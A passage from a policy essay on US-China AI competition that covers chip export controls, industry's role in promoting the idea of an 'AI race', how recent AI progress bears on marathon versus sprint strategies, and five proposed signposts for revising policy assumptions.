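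The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some foundational technologies. Neither explanation mentioned AGI. The claim that officials designed the controls to win a race to AGI comes from later reporting. It fits the background of some of the people involved, such as Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, but it fits the reasons the administration gave after ChatGPT's release better than those it gave before.

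Donald Trump continued to treat AI competition as a race but changed the definition of winning. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. But his AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Their assumption was closer to the marathon view than to the sprint view, although it kept the word "race" from the sprint view.

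Decisions on chips then moved back and forth. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In July it reversed that decision. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The rule of November 2026 then tightened controls on sales to data centres abroad. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own, while supporters of controls cited the same race as a reason to deny China the chips. Because the premise of a race can justify both selling a chip and withholding it, it has done little to constrain the debate. Trade bargaining also shaped these decisions, so they are an imperfect guide to what officials believed.

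The assumption of a race for AI dominance may still have made other questions harder to raise. When the Action Plan came out, the China scholar Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told colleagues that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. AI Frontiers argued that Washington's fixation on breakaway dominance had distracted it from diplomacy and from deciding which values American AI should carry.

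### Did industry create the axiom?

Companies have promoted the assumption that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer, which gathered these examples, also counted more than 30 references to China in OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan.

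These examples show companies citing the race to ask for money or resist regulation, but they are weaker evidence that companies created the belief in it. China's 2017 plan was real, and Pentagon officials had their own reasons to take it seriously. Some of those who shaped the Biden controls came from research groups worried about catastrophic risk and funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports Transformer. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere.

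Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has campaigned for tight chip controls. Nvidia has called them misguided, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. If the industry had designed the axiom to serve its interests, it would be odd for the axiom's most important policy to cost the largest chip company billions of dollars in sales. Most likely, officials and companies both came to believe in a race, and each company then used that belief to argue for the policies it wanted.

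### What the results of 2026 tested

Webster's August 2025 recommendation was based on the premise that AGI was unlikely in the near term. Since then, AI has solved important open problems in mathematics and helped the makers of Firefox fix far more security bugs than usual. Many AI lab leaders expect superintelligence within a few years, though Segal noted that other researchers are more sceptical. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, more recently estimated a 50% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 25% chance before 2028.

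Webster's premise is therefore harder to defend. So is AI Frontiers' June 2026 judgement that even optimistic researchers were losing faith that AI would rapidly improve itself. That September, Amodei wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer.

The same results leave most of the other premises where they were.

| View | What the results strain | What they leave open |
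|---|---|---|
| Marathon | That AGI is unlikely soon | Whether leads erode, and whether advantage comes mainly from use |
| Sceptic | That AI will affect security slowly, at least in cyber operations | Whether it will affect growth and conventional forces slowly |
| Sprint | Little so far | Whether a lead would be decisive, and whether China is racing |

A mathematical proof found by an AI system is good evidence of how capable AI has become, but it doesn't show whether a rival can copy that system. Chinese models were still only months behind in November 2026, a gap within the range of earlier years. Someone who sees AI competition as a marathon could therefore accept every result of the past year and still believe that leads erode.

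Suppose officials thought in August 2025 that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a few years, and have since doubled that to 50%. They also think that if AGI arrives, the first country to build it has a 30% chance of gaining a decisive lead. The overall chance of a decisive lead has then risen from 7.5% to 15%. In the earlier example where a rival's lead is a disaster and a sprint always works, the threshold for sprinting was about 13%, so these officials should now switch to a sprint. If the sprint might fail, the threshold was 23%, so they should stay with the marathon. Even a large change in expectations about AGI may not change the policy unless officials also revise their view of how long leads last.

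Webster chose the marathon assumption partly because it was easy to adjust, and that reason still holds. But the advice to prepare for a sprint is now more urgent than the advice to run a marathon.

### Five illustrative signposts

Officials can make an assumption easier to revise by attaching signposts to it, as assumption-based planning recommends. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each includes a starting point for measuring change.

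| Signpost | Starting point | Threshold | Policy it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag in frontier models | Seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, on Epoch AI's index | Over 12 months, or under 3, for a full year | Frontier funding: use part of a long lead for safety work, or move money to cyber defence and exports if the lead nearly disappears |
| Speed of AI research | Software efficiency doubles about every six months | It doubles every three months or faster in two successive half-years | Webster's reserve campus: begin building, and seek talks on a joint slowdown |
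| Computing power | The United States has five to seven times China's total | Under three times for a full year | Chip controls: loosen those that no longer cause much delay |
| Chinese centralisation | No concerted state effort to pool computing power | One project controls over a quarter of China's advanced chips | Any unilateral American slowdown: make it depend on Chinese restraint |
| Economic growth | Cowen's guess that AI will add a quarter to half a point a year | Under a quarter of a point, or over one point, by the end of 2029 | Public subsidies: shift them towards ships and weapons, or towards wider adoption of AI |

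Officials would have to define each measure as well as each threshold. Segal's figures for May 2025 give the United States about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Kahl's estimate for January 2026 implies a ratio of seven to one. The American advantage may have grown in those eight months, or Segal and Kahl may have counted different things.

The fourth signpost is whether China centralises its computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI at scale would need to do. According to Transformer, it has not done so. Centralisation would be more informative than speeches about AGI, since pooling scarce chips takes them away from companies with customers to serve, but it is also the signpost China could most easily hide. The fifth, economic growth, would be the slowest to appear, and economists would argue about how much of it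 came from AI.

More signposts also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold by accident at any reading. If the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Requiring the same signpost to cross its threshold at two successive readings cuts that to about 5%, but officials must wait for the second reading. For the signpost that tracks the speed of AI research, the wait is six months, which may be too long if the race is short. A reasonable compromise is to take cheap steps after the first reading, such as securing permits for the campus, and to spend heavily only after the second.

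### Why officials ignore signposts

Sunk costs are one reason officials are slow to revise their assumptions. After spending $110 billion on the first half of a $220 billion campus, few would want to announce that AI progress has slowed. Continuing can still be right. If the finished campus would be worth $150 billion and the half-built one nothing, starting was a mistake, but spending the remaining $110 billion brings a gain of $40 billion. If the finished campus would be worth only $90 billion, they should stop. But officials who don't want to admit a mistake can also justify continuing by raising their estimate of the campus's value. Private companies have similar motives and more money at stake. The Cipher Brief put American technology firms' commitments at more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027.

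When estimates conflict, an official who wanted to keep the existing policy could pick the convenient one without saying anything false. The Cipher Brief said in 2026 that China's lag had shrunk to two or three months, while in November Dan Wang put it at six to nine months. The first estimate would place the lag at or below its lower threshold, and the second would place it well above. Naming Epoch AI's index in advance as the measure makes such a choice harder, though it wouldn't help if a laboratory kept its best model secret.

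Institutions also have interests in what a signpost shows. In the October 1953 meeting, the defence secretary asked who was on which side, and Eisenhower said he would rather not know, because the Council would work better if that were not an issue. He could do without knowing because he had spent his career in the army and could judge military claims himself. Few officials can judge claims about AI that way. The laboratories hold the best data on how fast AI is speeding up research, and they benefit from reporting rapid progress when they raise money and slower progress when a government is considering a pause.

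The National Security Council set a signpost for NSC 162/2 by stating that the paper's conclusions held only while the United States could still retaliate after a surprise attack. It ordered continuing examination of that ability and periodic reports on it. Expert panels examined the danger in 1955 and 1957, but Hudson recounts that leaks from the second panel annoyed Eisenhower and led him to doubt its usefulness. To use the five signposts above, a government would need its own testers inside the laboratories and a date on which the president had to hear from them.
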